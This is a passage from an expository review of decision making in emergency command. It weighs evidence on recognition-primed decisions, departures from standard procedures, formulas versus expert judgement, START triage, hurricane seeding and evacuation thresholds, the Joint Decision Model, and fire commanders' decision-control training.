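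One could revise the model to let commanders lower their standards as time runs out, so that an action unacceptable at first becomes acceptable when the alternative is certain death. Commanders probably do something like this, and the officer on the overpass may have settled for the belt partly because two tired firefighters could not hold the woman much longer. But this means comparing each option with the result of doing nothing, and the model was supposed to make that kind of comparison unnecessary.

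Expected utility only ranks options, so it handles bad ones the same way as good ones. In Alison and colleagues' definition of inertia, the decision maker faces a dilemma in which the outcomes seem equally bad. If they really are equal, expected utility implies that the commander can pick any option and that only delay adds harm.

If two bad options only look equal, some thought may be worthwhile, but not much. Suppose four people will die under one option and five under the other, and the commander cannot tell which is which. Picking at random leads to 4.5 deaths on average, so finding the better option saves half a life on average. If one more person dies for every 20 minutes of delay, ten minutes' thought cancels that gain, even if it always finds the better option. These numbers are invented, but the harder it is to tell two options apart, the less there usually is to gain by doing so.

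That argument may not persuade a commander who expects to regret deaths from giving an order more than deaths from waiting. A decision theorist can count regret as part of the outcome, but a fire service would hardly want its officers to sacrifice residents' lives to spare themselves regret.

Recognition can also keep a commander from seeing a choice as a dilemma. The commander of the apartment fire gave up the building to save the residents, and nothing in the account suggests that he agonised over it. He recognised the fire as one that called for search and rescue, so he did not experience the choice as one between two losses. The RPD model therefore helps explain least-worst choices that commanders have been prepared for, but it explains little about those that are new to them.

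### Following the rule at the wrong time

British fire services try to cover unfamiliar emergencies by giving commanders operational discretion, which is permission to depart from a standard operating procedure to save life, stop an incident escalating, or prevent others from putting themselves in danger because nobody is acting. Butler, Bowers and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures*, tested whether commanders use this discretion where the guidance allows.

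Forty-three commanders from 15 British fire services took part, with an average of nearly 23 years' service. Each ran two simulated incidents on the same day, with moving images on a large screen and people playing police officers, relatives and advisers. About half did the incidents in one order and the rest in the other.

In one incident, five young children had fallen down a deep sinkhole in a remote place. The procedure was to call in specialist rope-rescue teams and plan the rescue with them. A commander using discretion might instead lower a firefighter at once on equipment that could not pull anyone back up, or send a crew down two ladders tied together. The guidance allowed this because lives were at risk. The other incident was a contained fire in a high-rise flat that posed little danger to anyone. The procedure was to send in one crew to fight the fire and another to protect the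 escape route. A commander using discretion might send in the first crew without the second, but the guidance gave no grounds for that.

| | Used discretion at the flat fire | Followed the procedure at the flat fire |
|---|---|---|
| Used discretion at the sinkhole | 5 | 5 |
| Followed the procedure at the sinkhole | 18 | 15 |

Five commanders (top right-hand cell) used discretion only where the guidance allowed it, departing from the procedure at the sinkhole but not at the routine fire. Eighteen did the reverse, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In total, 23 commanders departed from the procedure at the fire and ten at the sinkhole.

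Butler and colleagues had predicted this from laboratory research on acute stress. When people have to give a speech or hold a hand in ice-cold water, they rely more on automatic responses and less on weighing options. In gambling tasks, for example, stress makes common biases worse, and stress hormones shift behaviour from pursuing a goal towards habit. Saving children's lives is stressful, so the conditions that give commanders discretion may also make them less able to use it. Stress may have this effect by taking up attention needed to deliberate or to understand the situation.

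The stress measures support part of this. Before and after each incident, the researchers took a drop of blood and tested how strongly the white blood cells responded to a chemical, because a recent shock weakens their response. This response fell after the sinkhole but not after the flat fire. The commanders' own stress ratings differed less between the incidents. They rose during both, and were clearly higher for the sinkhole at only one of four points, averaging 5.3 out of 10 compared with 4.8 for the flat fire.

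The evidence linking stress to the decisions is weaker. Butler and colleagues compared the two incidents but did not report whether the commanders who were most stressed at the sinkhole were the ones who kept to the procedure. The incidents also differed in many other ways. For example, commanders are more used to flat fires than sinkholes. At the fire, discretion could mean skipping the second crew to save time, as many commanders may have done before. At the sinkhole, it meant lowering a firefighter into a hole with no way out, a frightening improvisation. The results could therefore reflect what each departure from procedure involved more than how stressed the commanders were. Butler and colleagues accepted that the incidents might affect stress and discretion independently but argued that this would leave the pattern unexplained, though the nature of the departures offers one explanation.

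Stress also does not explain the departures from procedure at the flat fire. If calmer commanders deliberate better, the 23 who departed should have seen that the procedure suited the incident. Some may have been thinking of Grenfell, which had burned two years earlier, and worried that the fire would spread. Others may have acted from habit. Departing from a rule does not show how much a commander deliberated. The rescue commander who pushed the roof off a crashed car departed from the standard method after a few seconds of imagining the alternative, and an officer who takes a familiar shortcut may not think at all.

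The commanders who waited at the sinkhole may not have been wrong either, because guidance that permits a departure does not require one. A little analysis could have helped, since the simulation lasted about half an hour, an adviser on rope rescue was available, and the choice was between acting now and waiting. The firefighter could not bring the children up, so the only benefit of going early was the help he could give them below before the specialists came. If every life counts equally and he ran a one-in-ten risk of being killed, going early would have to cut each of the five children's risk of dying by more than two percentage points to be worthwhile. No commander could estimate that precisely, but one could ask the adviser how long the specialists would take and how a firefighter could help in the meantime. If a child was bleeding and the team was an hour away, he should probably go.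 If all five were talking and the team was ten minutes away, he should wait.

The comparison is even easier at the flat fire because nobody needed rescuing. A commander who sent a crew in without protection put firefighters at greater risk to save some time and perhaps some property. He could have seen this in a few seconds, and the procedure already included a second crew because somebody had thought it through beforehand.

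## When do rules and calculations do better than judgement on the scene?

A prepared rule, like the two-crew procedure for a flat fire, can be better than the judgement of the person applying it. Psychologists have compared the two since the 1950s, though mostly in work on patients and students rather than fires. The rules have done better than most professionals expected.

### Formulas against clinicians

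In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which people (mostly clinical psychologists) and simple statistical formulas had forecast the same outcomes, such as success at college, violence or a return to crime. The formulas used only part of the information that the clinicians had, yet they were more accurate in almost every study. Kahneman and Klein cite a review from 2000 that covered 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. The formula did better in 63, the clinician did better in eight, and the other 65 showed no real difference.

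The formula matched or beat the clinician in 94% of the studies, but nearly half of all the studies were ties. When the two tie, a hospital or bank has reason to use the formula because it is cheaper. At an emergency, the person may be the better choice, because they are there anyway and can notice things the formula leaves out.

A formula can outperform clinicians even when it has less information. Meehl thought one reason was that clinicians neglected base rates, meaning how common an outcome is in general. Another reason is that clinicians are inconsistent, and may judge the same case differently from one day to the next.

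### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, showed how much this inconsistency matters using the 29 clinical psychologists mentioned earlier. Each rated the test profiles of 861 patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 test scores that best reproduced the ratings. He did not use the true diagnoses to build these models, so they could reflect only the psychologist's own judgement. Even so, 86% of the models predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist they were based on.

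The gain was small. Accuracy here is a correlation, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect, and the typical psychologist scored 0.28 and the typical model 0.31. The equation Goldberg used explains why there was a gain and why it was no bigger:

gain = G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₛ is how closely a weighted sum can reproduce the judge's ratings, and Rₑ is how closely a weighted sum can predict the true diagnosis. G is how well those two weighted sums agree. C measures the accuracy of the part of the judge's thinking that the model leaves out. For the typical psychologist, the first half of the equation, the benefit of removing inconsistency, is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23 = 0.07. The second half, the loss of insight that a weighted sum cannot express, is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.05. The difference between the two, calculated before rounding, is about 0.03.

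This also suggests when a commander should do better than the formula. The quiet in the hot house was a warning, though it would have been reassuring in a cool room. A formula that adds up points for each sign would have taken points off for the quiet and made the house look safer. When an expert's knowledge lies mainly in such combinations of signs, C is large and the expert does better than the model.

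Goldberg also reduced inconsistency by averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists, so that one person's lapses had less effect. The average scored 0.35, better than the typical model, and modelling the average did not improve it. But few incident commanders can consult that many colleagues.

The weights in a formula hardly need to be right. Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), reported that giving every score in Goldberg's data equal weight produced a correlation of 0.34, and that even random weights with the correct signs averaged 0.30. Dawes's main practical example was the Denver police's request for a new bullet, which met fierce opposition. Ballistics experts rated the available bullets for stopping power, severity of injury and danger to bystanders, and the city gave the three ratings equal weight. The bullet chosen this way was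 better on all three than the one the police were using. Nobody had noticed it while the two sides were arguing over particular bullets instead of the qualities they wanted in one.

### When should an algorithm replace a person?

Kahneman and Klein drew a narrower conclusion from this research than Meehl's admirers often do, arguing that algorithms clearly outperform people in two situations. In one, the cues are so weak that people cannot find them or use them consistently, as when a bank predicts which few borrowers will default. In the other, the task is so predictable that the only danger is a lapse of attention. Tracking a firefighter's air supply, for example, takes an easy calculation, but someone searching a smoky bedroom may forget to do it. Between these extremes, where there are good cues and plenty of feedback, people usually learn the cues.

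Klein's colleagues in naturalistic research also insist that a good algorithm is hard to build, and Kahneman agreed with their conditions:

- The builders are confident that they have listed the right variables.
- They can measure the outcome reliably.
- They have a body of similar cases.
- The benefit justifies the investment.
- Changing conditions are unlikely to make the algorithm obsolete.

The choice between sending a crew into a house and fighting the fire from outside meets several of these conditions poorly. A fire service can count deaths, but it cannot observe what would have happened under the other order, and new building materials keep changing how long a floor lasts. Triage, the sorting of casualties by urgency, meets the conditions better because hospitals have records of the breathing, pulse and responsiveness of many thousands of injured people, and of whether they survived.

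### Setting a threshold in advance

A service can do the calculation beforehand and send only the result to the scene, as with Brown's order about the whites of their eyes. Suppose that acting on a warning has a cost but prevents a loss if the disaster happens. Acting has the higher expected utility when the probability of the disaster is greater than the cost divided by the loss. If moving patients out of a riverside hospital costs a twentieth of what a flooded ward would, the manager should move them once the chance of a flood passes 5%. On the day, someone only has to compare a forecast with that number.

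The loss differs from person to person, so a single threshold cannot suit everyone. A farmer who can move his cattle in an hour at little cost should act on a much lower probability than a factory owner who has to shut a production line.

Few warning systems use decision theory to decide when to warn. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* reviews systems for severe weather, tsunamis, volcanoes and floods, and finds that agencies generally issue a warning when the predicted size or probability of a hazard passes a threshold. They often choose that threshold from experience, for instance from past damage in the area, so it is unclear whether it is the best one for any particular set of losses. Martina and colleagues, however, used decision theory to calculate how much rain should trigger a flood warning on particular stretches of river. A duty officer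 can apply their thresholds by comparing them with measured rainfall.

### Sorting the injured

Triage is the best-known rule of this kind in emergency work. In the 1980s a hospital and a fire department in Newport Beach, California, devised START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment) for incidents with more casualties than responders can treat at once. It has these steps:

1. The responder tells everyone who can walk to go to a particular place, and labels them "minor".
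2. For each remaining casualty, the responder checks breathing. If there is none, the responder opens the airway. A casualty who still does not breathe is labelled "deceased", and one who starts to breathe is "immediate".
3. A casualty breathing more than 30 times a minute is "immediate".
4. So is a casualty with no pulse at the wrist, or whose fingertip takes more than two seconds to regain its colour after a squeeze.
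5. So is one who cannot follow a simple instruction, such as "squeeze my hand".
6. Everyone else is "delayed".

Responders then treat and move the "immediate" group first. The second step involves an ethical decision. On an ordinary day a paramedic would try to resuscitate somebody who has stopped breathing, but at a train crash this could take ten minutes, and several others could bleed to death in that time. Someone made that decision in advance so that the paramedic does not have to make it at the scene.

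*METASTART* (Franc and colleagues, 2022) combined the published studies of START and found that responders using it put about 73% of casualties in the right category. They rated roughly 14% as more urgent than they were and 10% as less urgent. The paper concluded that START was not accurate enough to be a reliable disaster tool. Most of the studies used exercises, paper cases or hospital records, because real disasters are rare and chaotic.

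In *Does START Triage Work?*, Kahn and colleagues (2009) compared the triage labels that 148 casualties received at the scene of a real train collision in southern California with what later happened to them in hospital.

| Category | Label at the scene | Category judged by hospital outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 22 | 2 |
| Delayed | 68 | 26 |
| Minor | 58 | 120 |

Responders rated urgency correctly for 66 people, too high for 79 and too low for three. Erring on the side of urgency is sensible, since a person rated too low may die waiting. But the "immediate" group included 20 people who did not need to go first along with the two who did, and if ambulances had been scarce, those two might have waited behind the others. We can't tell from the labels alone whether the errors came from START or from responders applying it loosely.

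Experienced responders may not need a triage algorithm such as START. In *Intuitive Versus Algorithmic Triage* (2018), Hart and colleagues staged a shooting with volunteer casualties and had some responders use START while others sorted people by overall first impression. The intuitive group took about 72 seconds per casualty and the START group about 107, a difference that would save a single responder more than half an hour with 60 casualties. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they rated people too high or too low. However, the casualties were actors, so the ratings could not be checked against survival. Agreement with START is also a weak test if START is wrong about one time in four.

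British emergency services have since moved partly towards relying on first impressions. Their Ten Second Triage tool does not require counting breaths or pulse, and paramedics, police officers and firefighters can all use it. This seems a good compromise, because the first people to reach the injured are often not clinicians, and a rule matters most to people without the training to rely on their impressions.

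START also doesn't account for the number of ambulances, but a method built by William Sacco and colleagues does. A responder scores each casualty's breathing, pulse and movement. A computer then combines the scores with survival records, experts' estimates of how fast people deteriorate, and the number of ambulances to find the order of transport expected to save the most lives. If there are few ambulances, the best order may be to take those whom a prompt operation is likely to save first and leave the worst injured until later. The method applies expected utility to triage, but its reported gains come from simulations, and it needs a working link between the crash site and a computer.

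### The decision to seed hurricanes

Some emergencies leave hours to decide, which is enough time for a full decision analysis if experts have done most of it in advance. The classic example is hurricane seeding, the US government's attempt from 1961 to weaken hurricanes by dropping silver iodide into their clouds. According to Chris Landsea of the US weather agency NOAA, the aim was to create a new ring of cloud outside the eyewall (the ring of violent storms around the eye) that would compete with the storm's natural circulation. Scientists seeded four hurricanes between 1961 and 1971, all far from land. They seeded Hurricane Debbie on two days in August 1969, and its peak winds fell by 31% after the first day's seeding and by 15% after the second.

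In *The Decision to Seed Hurricanes* (1972), Ronald Howard, James Matheson and Warner North examined whether the government should seed a hurricane heading for a city, leave it alone, or hold off and do more experiments. In light of Hurricane Debbie, they gave a probability of 0.49 that seeding weakens hurricanes on average, 0.49 that it has no average effect, and 0.02 that it strengthens them. They combined these probabilities with the natural changes in a storm's wind during the 12 hours or so before it reaches land, and with past damage figures.

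| Change in peak wind | Property damage ($ million) | Probability without seeding | Probability with seeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% stronger | 335.8 | 0.054 | 0.038 |
| 16% stronger | 191.1 | 0.206 | 0.143 |
| No change | 100.0 | 0.480 | 0.392 |
| 16% weaker | 46.7 | 0.206 | 0.255 |
| 34% weaker | 16.3 | 0.054 | 0.172 |

Multiplying each damage figure by its probability and adding the results gives an expected loss of $116 million without seeding and about $94 million with it, including the small cost of seeding. On this basis the government should seed.

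Hurricanes often strengthen naturally, and if a seeded one did so and wrecked a town, residents would blame the government. The damage figures leave this out, so the analysts added a "responsibility cost" to the bad outcomes of seeding. It equalled half the damage when the storm became 32% stronger, 30% of the damage when it became 16% stronger, and a small amount when nothing changed. This raised the expected loss with seeding to about $111 million. Seeding was still better, but only slightly, so the decision depended mainly on how much the government minded being blamed. The analysts recommended that the government permit seeding in an emergency and encourage more experiments. They also warned that seeding would place a "great responsibility" on policy makers, as Klima et al. (2011) report.

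The statistician Frederick Mosteller, in *Field Experimentation in Weather Modification*, thought that the article and the letters it provoked fell far short of the full cost-benefit study needed to guide research spending. Such a study would have to include the cost of lawsuits and losses in one region that offset gains in another. His criticism is fair, but the article had a narrower purpose, and it did separate the questions for meteorologists from the question of blame, which was for politicians.

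Scientists later found that unseeded hurricanes also form an outer ring of cloud and weaken for a while, and that hurricane clouds contain too little of the very cold liquid water that silver iodide needs. Debbie had probably weakened on its own. If seeding does nothing, the same damage table implies that seeding would have cost about $23 million more than leaving the storm alone, nearly all of it in responsibility costs. The method was sound, but the key probability, which rested largely on two days with one storm, was much too high. The recommendation to do more experiments held up, since scientists could find the error by experimenting. The government ended the project in 1983 without ever seeding a hurricane about to strike the coast.

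### When to order an evacuation

The US government gives officials in hurricane areas a program called HURREVAC to help them decide when to order an evacuation. Engineers estimate a county's clearance time, which is how long its residents need to get out by road. The calculation subtracts this from the forecast number of hours until winds of 39 miles per hour, which make driving dangerous, are likely to arrive. If the winds are due in 48 hours and the clearance time is 30 hours, officials must give the order within the next 18.

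The subtraction gives a deadline, but officials must still decide whether to evacuate at all, since the storm may turn away. To decide, they need the probability of dangerous winds in their own county. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a system that generates a large set of possible storms, each with its own track, strength and structure, and calculates the share that bring winds above 39, 58 or 74 miles per hour to a given place. An official can compare that share with a threshold like the hospital manager's. This makes the forecast more useful, provided officials act on it.

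Hurricane forecasts improve as the storm approaches, but the time left to evacuate shrinks. Eva Regnier (2008), in *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty*, modelled this trade-off using the tracks of past storms. She estimated that if large cities could decide 48 hours ahead instead of 72, they would save hundreds of millions of dollars a year on average by avoiding evacuations for storms that miss. The best investment may therefore be wider roads or more buses, because a shorter clearance time lets officials wait for a better forecast. In the terms used for the burning house, the option to wait makes information more valuable.

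There is less evidence that such tools change what officials do. In *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that officials had adequate warning 56 hours before Hurricane Katrina reached land, yet did not order everyone out of New Orleans until 19 hours before. Clearing the city was known to take far longer than that. Officials already had a calculation, and a more precise one probably would not have helped. The case for evacuation tools rests mostly on models like Regnier's. Comparing officials who use the tools with officials who do not would be difficult because each storm strikes only once.

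Wildfire planners run a model of fire spread backwards from a town to draw a line around it on a map. A fire crossing the line would take about as long to reach the town as the residents need to leave. When a fire reaches the line, the commander orders the evacuation without further calculation. The timing is reliable only if the assumptions about wind and traffic are right.

### What a rule costs

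In response to an earlier traffic jam, Paradise, California, divided itself into zones that would evacuate in turn. On 8 November 2018 a wind-driven fire reached the town about an hour and a half after it started, and embers lit new fires ahead of it in many places at once. There was no time to evacuate zone by zone. The roads jammed, and 85 people died in the fire, most of them in Paradise. The plan was designed for a slower fire and would probably have suited one.

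Rules can also fail in ordinary cases. A healthy baby may breathe 40 times a minute, so a responder who applies START strictly will label the baby "immediate". Paediatricians noticed this and wrote a separate version for children. A responder who knows how fast babies breathe can correct the error at once, if the service allows it.

Meehl gave an example of when to override a formula. The formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but you learn that he has just broken his leg. People are too ready, however, to depart from a good rule because a case feels special. Most of the commanders in Butler and colleagues' simulated flat fire departed from a procedure that suited it. A service can reduce this problem by listing the exceptions in advance, such as a casualty's age, so that the person on the scene needs a specific fact rather than a feeling to depart from the rule.

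Iserson (2024), in *Integrating Disaster Response Tools for Clinical Leadership*, argues by contrast that disaster management fails when leaders rigidly follow one plan. In a confusing situation, he says, they should ask questions such as who is affected and what the main goal is before falling back on a protocol. He keeps the protocol for clear cases, like a broken arm. The paper doesn't test this approach, and its most important gap is that a leader who misjudges which sort of case it is will confidently choose the wrong approach. Grenfell, for example, looked like a clear case to its first commander.

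People who supervise an algorithm also tend to become passive and less watchful, which Kahneman and Klein call automation bias. Their skills may then fade. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots still handled the controls well, but had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position and noticing that an instrument had failed. An evacuation official who has always read the deadline off a screen could have similar trouble when the network goes down. Practising without the tool can maintain these skills, but it uses some of the time the tool was meant to save.

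Distrust also limits how well rules work. Few people like to be replaced by a formula, and Kahneman and Klein point out that professionals resist even decision analysis, which leaves them in charge. Kahneman mostly saw this resistance as an obstacle to overcome, while Klein saw it as a reason to doubt the methods. In emergency work Klein has a point, because a crew that has seen a rule fail may not use it when it is right, and residents who have fled three hurricanes that missed may stay home for the fourth. An evacuation threshold set without accounting for this is too low, since each false alarm makes the next order less effective. An analyst can include this effect in the calculation, but somebody first has to measure how quickly false alarms reduce compliance.

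## Do decision models, checklists and training improve command?

Triage rules and evacuation thresholds settle part of a decision before anyone reaches the scene, whereas decision models, checklists and training are meant to help commanders make their own decisions better. Researchers have seldom tested whether people decide better after using them. They have mostly measured outcomes that are easier to assess, such as whether commanders follow the model, plan aloud or agree with experts.

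### The Joint Decision Model

When several services attend the same emergency, each sees a different part of it. Wilkinson (2020) reports in *Understanding how groups make strategic decisions in emergencies* that a reviewer of 32 major British emergencies between 1986 and 2010 repeatedly found that agencies had failed to work together at senior level. In 2012 the emergency services introduced the Joint Decision Model, adapted from a police model, to give them all the same way of reaching a decision.

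*The Joint Decision Model (JDM)*, from JESIP, the national programme for joint working, lists five steps that responders repeat until the emergency is over. They relate each decision to the shared aim of saving lives and reducing harm. The examples below are based on things people said in exercises that Wilkinson filmed.

| Step | What responders do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Gather information and intelligence | Share what each service knows | Ask how the casualties were hurt |
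| 2. Assess threats and risks and develop a working strategy | Judge the hazards together and agree what to aim for | Ask how risky it would be to evacuate residents |
| 3. Consider powers, policies and procedures | Check what the law and their own rules allow | Ask whether they can legally stop helicopters from filming |
| 4. Identify options and contingencies | Compare ways of reaching the aim, and prepare for setbacks | Ask where evacuees would go if the fire burned for two weeks |
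| 5. Take action and review what happened | Give the orders and see what they achieve | Call for help under the mutual aid plan |

According to JESIP's *Arrangements for joint working (Joint Decision Model)*, responders answer the questions "what, so what and what might?" in the first step. They also record every joint decision and the reasons for it in a shared log.

This is a stage model like the one fire services teach. The first step is situation assessment, the next three are planning, and the last is execution. Wilkinson finds it odd that responders develop a strategy before they identify options, since choosing a strategy should include considering alternatives. The order makes sense if "strategy" means an aim, such as keeping residents out of the smoke, and "options" means ways of achieving it, such as evacuating them or telling them to shut their windows. But people in a meeting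 can easily confuse the two meanings of "strategy", and may think they have chosen a course of action when they have only agreed on an aim.

According to the official doctrine, commanders who know the model well will think clearly under stress. Wilkinson repeatedly asked the agencies that developed the model for evidence that it helps, and they supplied none.

### What groups do with the model

In a major British emergency, senior people from the police, fire and ambulance services, health agencies, local councils and other bodies form a strategic coordinating group. If a chemical fire sends toxic smoke over a town, this group decides whether to evacuate. A tactical group then arranges transport and shelter, and responders knock on doors.

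Wilkinson, Cohen-Hatton and Honey (2019), in *Decision making in multi-agency groups at simulated major incident emergencies*, studied film of 18 multi-agency groups in a simulation suite. The groups averaged eight people, drawn from the agencies that would attend a real incident. Participants first had about an hour's training, which covered the decision model, and large posters of it hung on the walls. Some groups faced a fire at an industrial site, and others faced a collision between a passenger train and a truck carrying a hazardous substance, which caught fire. For each group, the researchers analysed a meeting of 45 to 60 minutes in which it had to make urgent decisions.

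They also studied six larger meetings, of 20 to 28 people, from Exercise Unified Response in London in 2016. The four-day exercise simulated a building collapse at Waterloo station, with 4,000 responders and 2,500 volunteer casualties.

The researchers sorted what people said into the five steps and traced the order. In both sets of meetings, people mostly gathered information, developed strategy and took action, and seldom discussed powers or options. Under the model, a group that has developed a strategy should consider its powers next. The 18 groups left the strategy step nearly ten times per meeting on average, but moved to powers 0.2 times. They went straight to action 4.7 times, back to information 3.8 times and on to options about once. None of the 163 decisions that Wilkinson examined followed the full sequence.

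A group can consider a step without discussing it. Senior officers may already know what powers they have, and each may have discussed options with their own staff before the meeting. The coding probably also understates how often groups weighed alternatives. A question about the risks of evacuating was coded as developing a strategy, although it compares leaving with staying. Under the doctrine, good results also matter more than following the steps, particularly when time is short.

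Wilkinson later recoded the same 18 meetings using the simpler stages of assessment, planning and execution. After assessing the situation, groups planned more often than they acted, whereas the individual fire commanders that Cohen-Hatton and colleagues filmed acted more often than they planned. So the groups did plan, but they seldom planned more than one course of action.

These groups voiced few alternatives, although they had most of an hour. That is harder to excuse than it would be at a house fire. JESIP tells responders that there will "almost always be more than one way" to reach the result they want. Klein thought that people would rely less on recognition when they have to justify a decision or satisfy several parties, and these groups had to do both. Wilkinson suggests that members may have wanted to keep the peace, or may not have felt free to contradict the chair, but the study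 tested neither idea.

The groups also differed a good deal from one another. Some shuttled between information and strategy, while others kept returning to action. Groups that shuttled more took more steps to decide whether to evacuate residents, and five of the 18 had not decided by the end of the meeting. Decision inertia might explain some of this, but the organisers had explicitly asked only half of the groups to decide on evacuation.

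The organisers wrote the scenarios to have no clearly right answer, so no one can say which groups decided better. No group worked without the model, either. The study therefore shows that groups don't follow the sequence after training, but not whether following it would help them do better or whether they would have done worse without the training.

Researchers at CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, reported a different problem after giving 13 multi-agency teams the same simulated terrorist gun attack and comparing their decisions and goals. They argued that "save life" is too abstract to coordinate a response because the services turn it into different priorities. For instance, police officers may try to save lives by finding the gunmen and paramedics by reaching the wounded, and they can get in each other's way even though they share the same aim. The researchers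 proposed a model in which each service makes its own priorities clear to the others. The proposal is sensible, but it needs the same kind of test as the current model.

### A check after recognition

Cohen-Hatton and Honey did not try to force commanders, who usually go straight from assessment to action, through a full planning stage. Their decision controls are three questions to ask once an action has come to mind:

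1. Why am I doing this?
2. What do I expect to happen?
3. Are the benefits worth the risks?

In this hybrid method, the commander arrives at an action through recognition and checks it with a short analysis. The first two questions require the commander to state the goal and the expectation that, in the RPD model, come with recognition. An officer acting from habit may find that they have neither. The third question is a rough form of expected utility, without numbers or a list of alternatives.

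Cohen-Hatton and Honey give the example of a house fire with people trapped inside. Hearing about them may prompt the commander to send in a crew at once, but if the smoke suggests that a backdraft is about to happen, the crew needs to do something else first. A commander who stops to ask what will happen when the door opens has a chance to consider both the trapped people and the risk of a backdraft.

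The questions help commanders test an idea but not come up with a better one. They might have helped the commander on the overpass see the problem with the belt, but they would not have made him think of a rope.

### The decision-control experiments

Cohen-Hatton and Honey ran three experiments in which they randomly assigned British fire commanders to standard training or training in the decision controls. Both took about an hour and included 11 short film clips of a rescue from a car in floodwater. After each clip, commanders said what they would do next. The standard group explained their choices in their usual way, while the others answered by referring to the three questions. Neither group received feedback on their answers.

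The commanders then took charge of simulated incidents. In one, a distraught parent said a child was inside a burning house. In another, a casualty was stuck in a crashed car that turned out to be an undercover police vehicle, whose hidden cameras made it hard to cut open. In the third, a fire in a skip spread to a shop. Each incident had ten scripted events, a few of them unexpected, such as a sudden rise in temperature while someone still needed rescuing.

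The first experiment used virtual-reality headsets. Two of its 48 commanders got motion sickness and dropped out. The second used the same three incidents on a training ground, with a real fire engine and a crew of five. Ten commanders completed it. For the third, the researchers set fire to a disused building to recreate the house fire, and 24 commanders responded as they would to a real call. The crews did not know which training their commander had received.

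With standard training, commanders were more likely to act than to plan after assessing the situation, in all three experiments. With decision-control training, they were more likely to plan in virtual reality, and about equally likely to plan or act in the other two. The differences between the groups were very large, at 1.6 to 2.8 standard deviations. (Psychologists usually call 0.8 large.)

The other results are averages per commander, with the decision-control group first and the standard group second.

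| | Virtual reality (three incidents) | Training ground (three incidents) | Live burn (one incident) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanders | 46 | 10 | 24 |
| Times they anticipated what would happen | 11.8 / 5.0 | 4.8 / 3.2 | 4.9 / 0.9 |
| Mentions of goals | 16.3 / 7.7 | 24.4 / 9.6 | 8.8 / 4.6 |
| Mentions of expected results | 8.9 / 3.3 | 5.6 / 1.6 | 4.2 / 1.4 |
| Mentions of benefits and risks | 2.4 / 1.3 | 2.2 / 1.8 | 2.3 / 0.8 |
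| Seconds to respond to an unexpected event | 4.5 / 5.7 | 1.8 / 2.6 | 2.7 / 1.5 |

The gain in anticipation was statistically significant in virtual reality and in the live burn, but not on the training ground, where each group had only five commanders. In the live burn, commanders with the new training anticipated what would happen at about 26% of the points where they moved on from assessment, compared with 5% for the others.

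Commanders used the third question least, mentioning benefits and risks only about twice in the whole house fire. In two of the three experiments, the training did not significantly increase how often they did so. The training therefore strengthened the parts of the check closest to recognition much more than the part that comes from decision theory. This could be a weakness, because how much risk to accept is the part of intuition that officers learn least well from real fires.

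The three extra questions did not slow commanders much or lead to much more deliberation. Once they had a plan, commanders in both groups were more likely to carry it out than to go back for more information, and in the live burn this tendency was stronger among those who had learned the decision controls. None of the differences in response time was significant. However, those who had learned the controls were slower in the live burn, the most realistic of the three tests, and with 24 commanders the data fit anything from no delay to a delay of about 2.6 seconds. The researchers timed only the response to unexpected events, not how long commanders took over the questions.

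Taking a few seconds to ask the questions would usually be worthwhile. In the invented house fire, each minute's delay reduced the chance of rescuing a trapped person by 0.1, and checking the floor was better than entering at once if there was a 40% chance that it was weak. Questions that took ten seconds would be worth asking if they led the commander to check the floor, instead of entering at once, in at least one in four such fires.

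It is still unknown whether they improve decisions. Cohen-Hatton and Honey state that they had no direct evidence that communication improved and did not know whether the decisions were any better. They measured planning by what commanders said and did on film. Commanders given the new training had just practised explaining their goals and expectations aloud, so some may have voiced plans that the others kept to themselves. That would still be useful, because a crew can't follow a plan it hasn't heard, but it would not mean that commanders were thinking differently. The commanders faced the simulated incidents soon after the training, within an hour in the first experiment, so the results don't show how long the effect lasts.

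A proper test would need a scene with a known wrong answer, such as Keren and colleagues' backdraft simulation, and many more people. If the training cut the share of commanders who made a dangerous choice from 20% to 10%, researchers would need about 200 in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting 400 commanders would be expensive, but it would cost far less than teaching a whole country's fire officers a method that made no difference.

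### From experiment to national guidance

British services adopted the decision controls quickly. According to Cardiff University, where the researchers worked, the controls entered the emergency services' joint doctrine in July 2016 and the national guidance for fire commanders. In 2019 fire services also began using THINCS, the Incident Command Skills system, to assess commanders. It includes training packages and a tablet app that assessors can use in exercises or at real incidents. The developers licensed it to the Fire Service College, a commercial training organisation.

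The experiments did not measure whether decisions were effective, so they don't establish the university's claim that the controls support people to make "more effective decisions when lives are at stake". The method's widespread adoption is evidence that services find it practical, which matters because commanders will not use a method they dislike.

Under the NFCC guidance, a fire commander uses the controls to prepare the fire service's own plan, then takes it to the other services, who use the Joint Decision Model to agree on shared objectives. The guidance also has commanders consider which cues they expect to see if an action is working. This usefully adds to the second question by giving the commander a specific sign to look for, such as smoke turning white when water reaches the seat of a fire.

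The case for using the controls in strategic groups is weaker. In 2020, four years after the controls entered the joint doctrine, Wilkinson noted that nobody had formally tested them in groups. The three questions could even reinforce the groups' habit of discussing a single course of action, because a group can answer them well about evacuation without considering alternatives. Wilkinson also recommends training group chairs and using an outside "red team" to challenge assumptions and suggest other options. A red team addresses the shortage of options more directly, but it also needs testing in these groups.

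### Training people to recognise more

The decision controls help commanders make better use of whatever they recognise. Another kind of training, of which ShadowBox is the best-known example, tries to improve recognition itself. *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) describes how it works. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, devised it to prepare firefighters for unusual events such as earthquakes and terrorist attacks.

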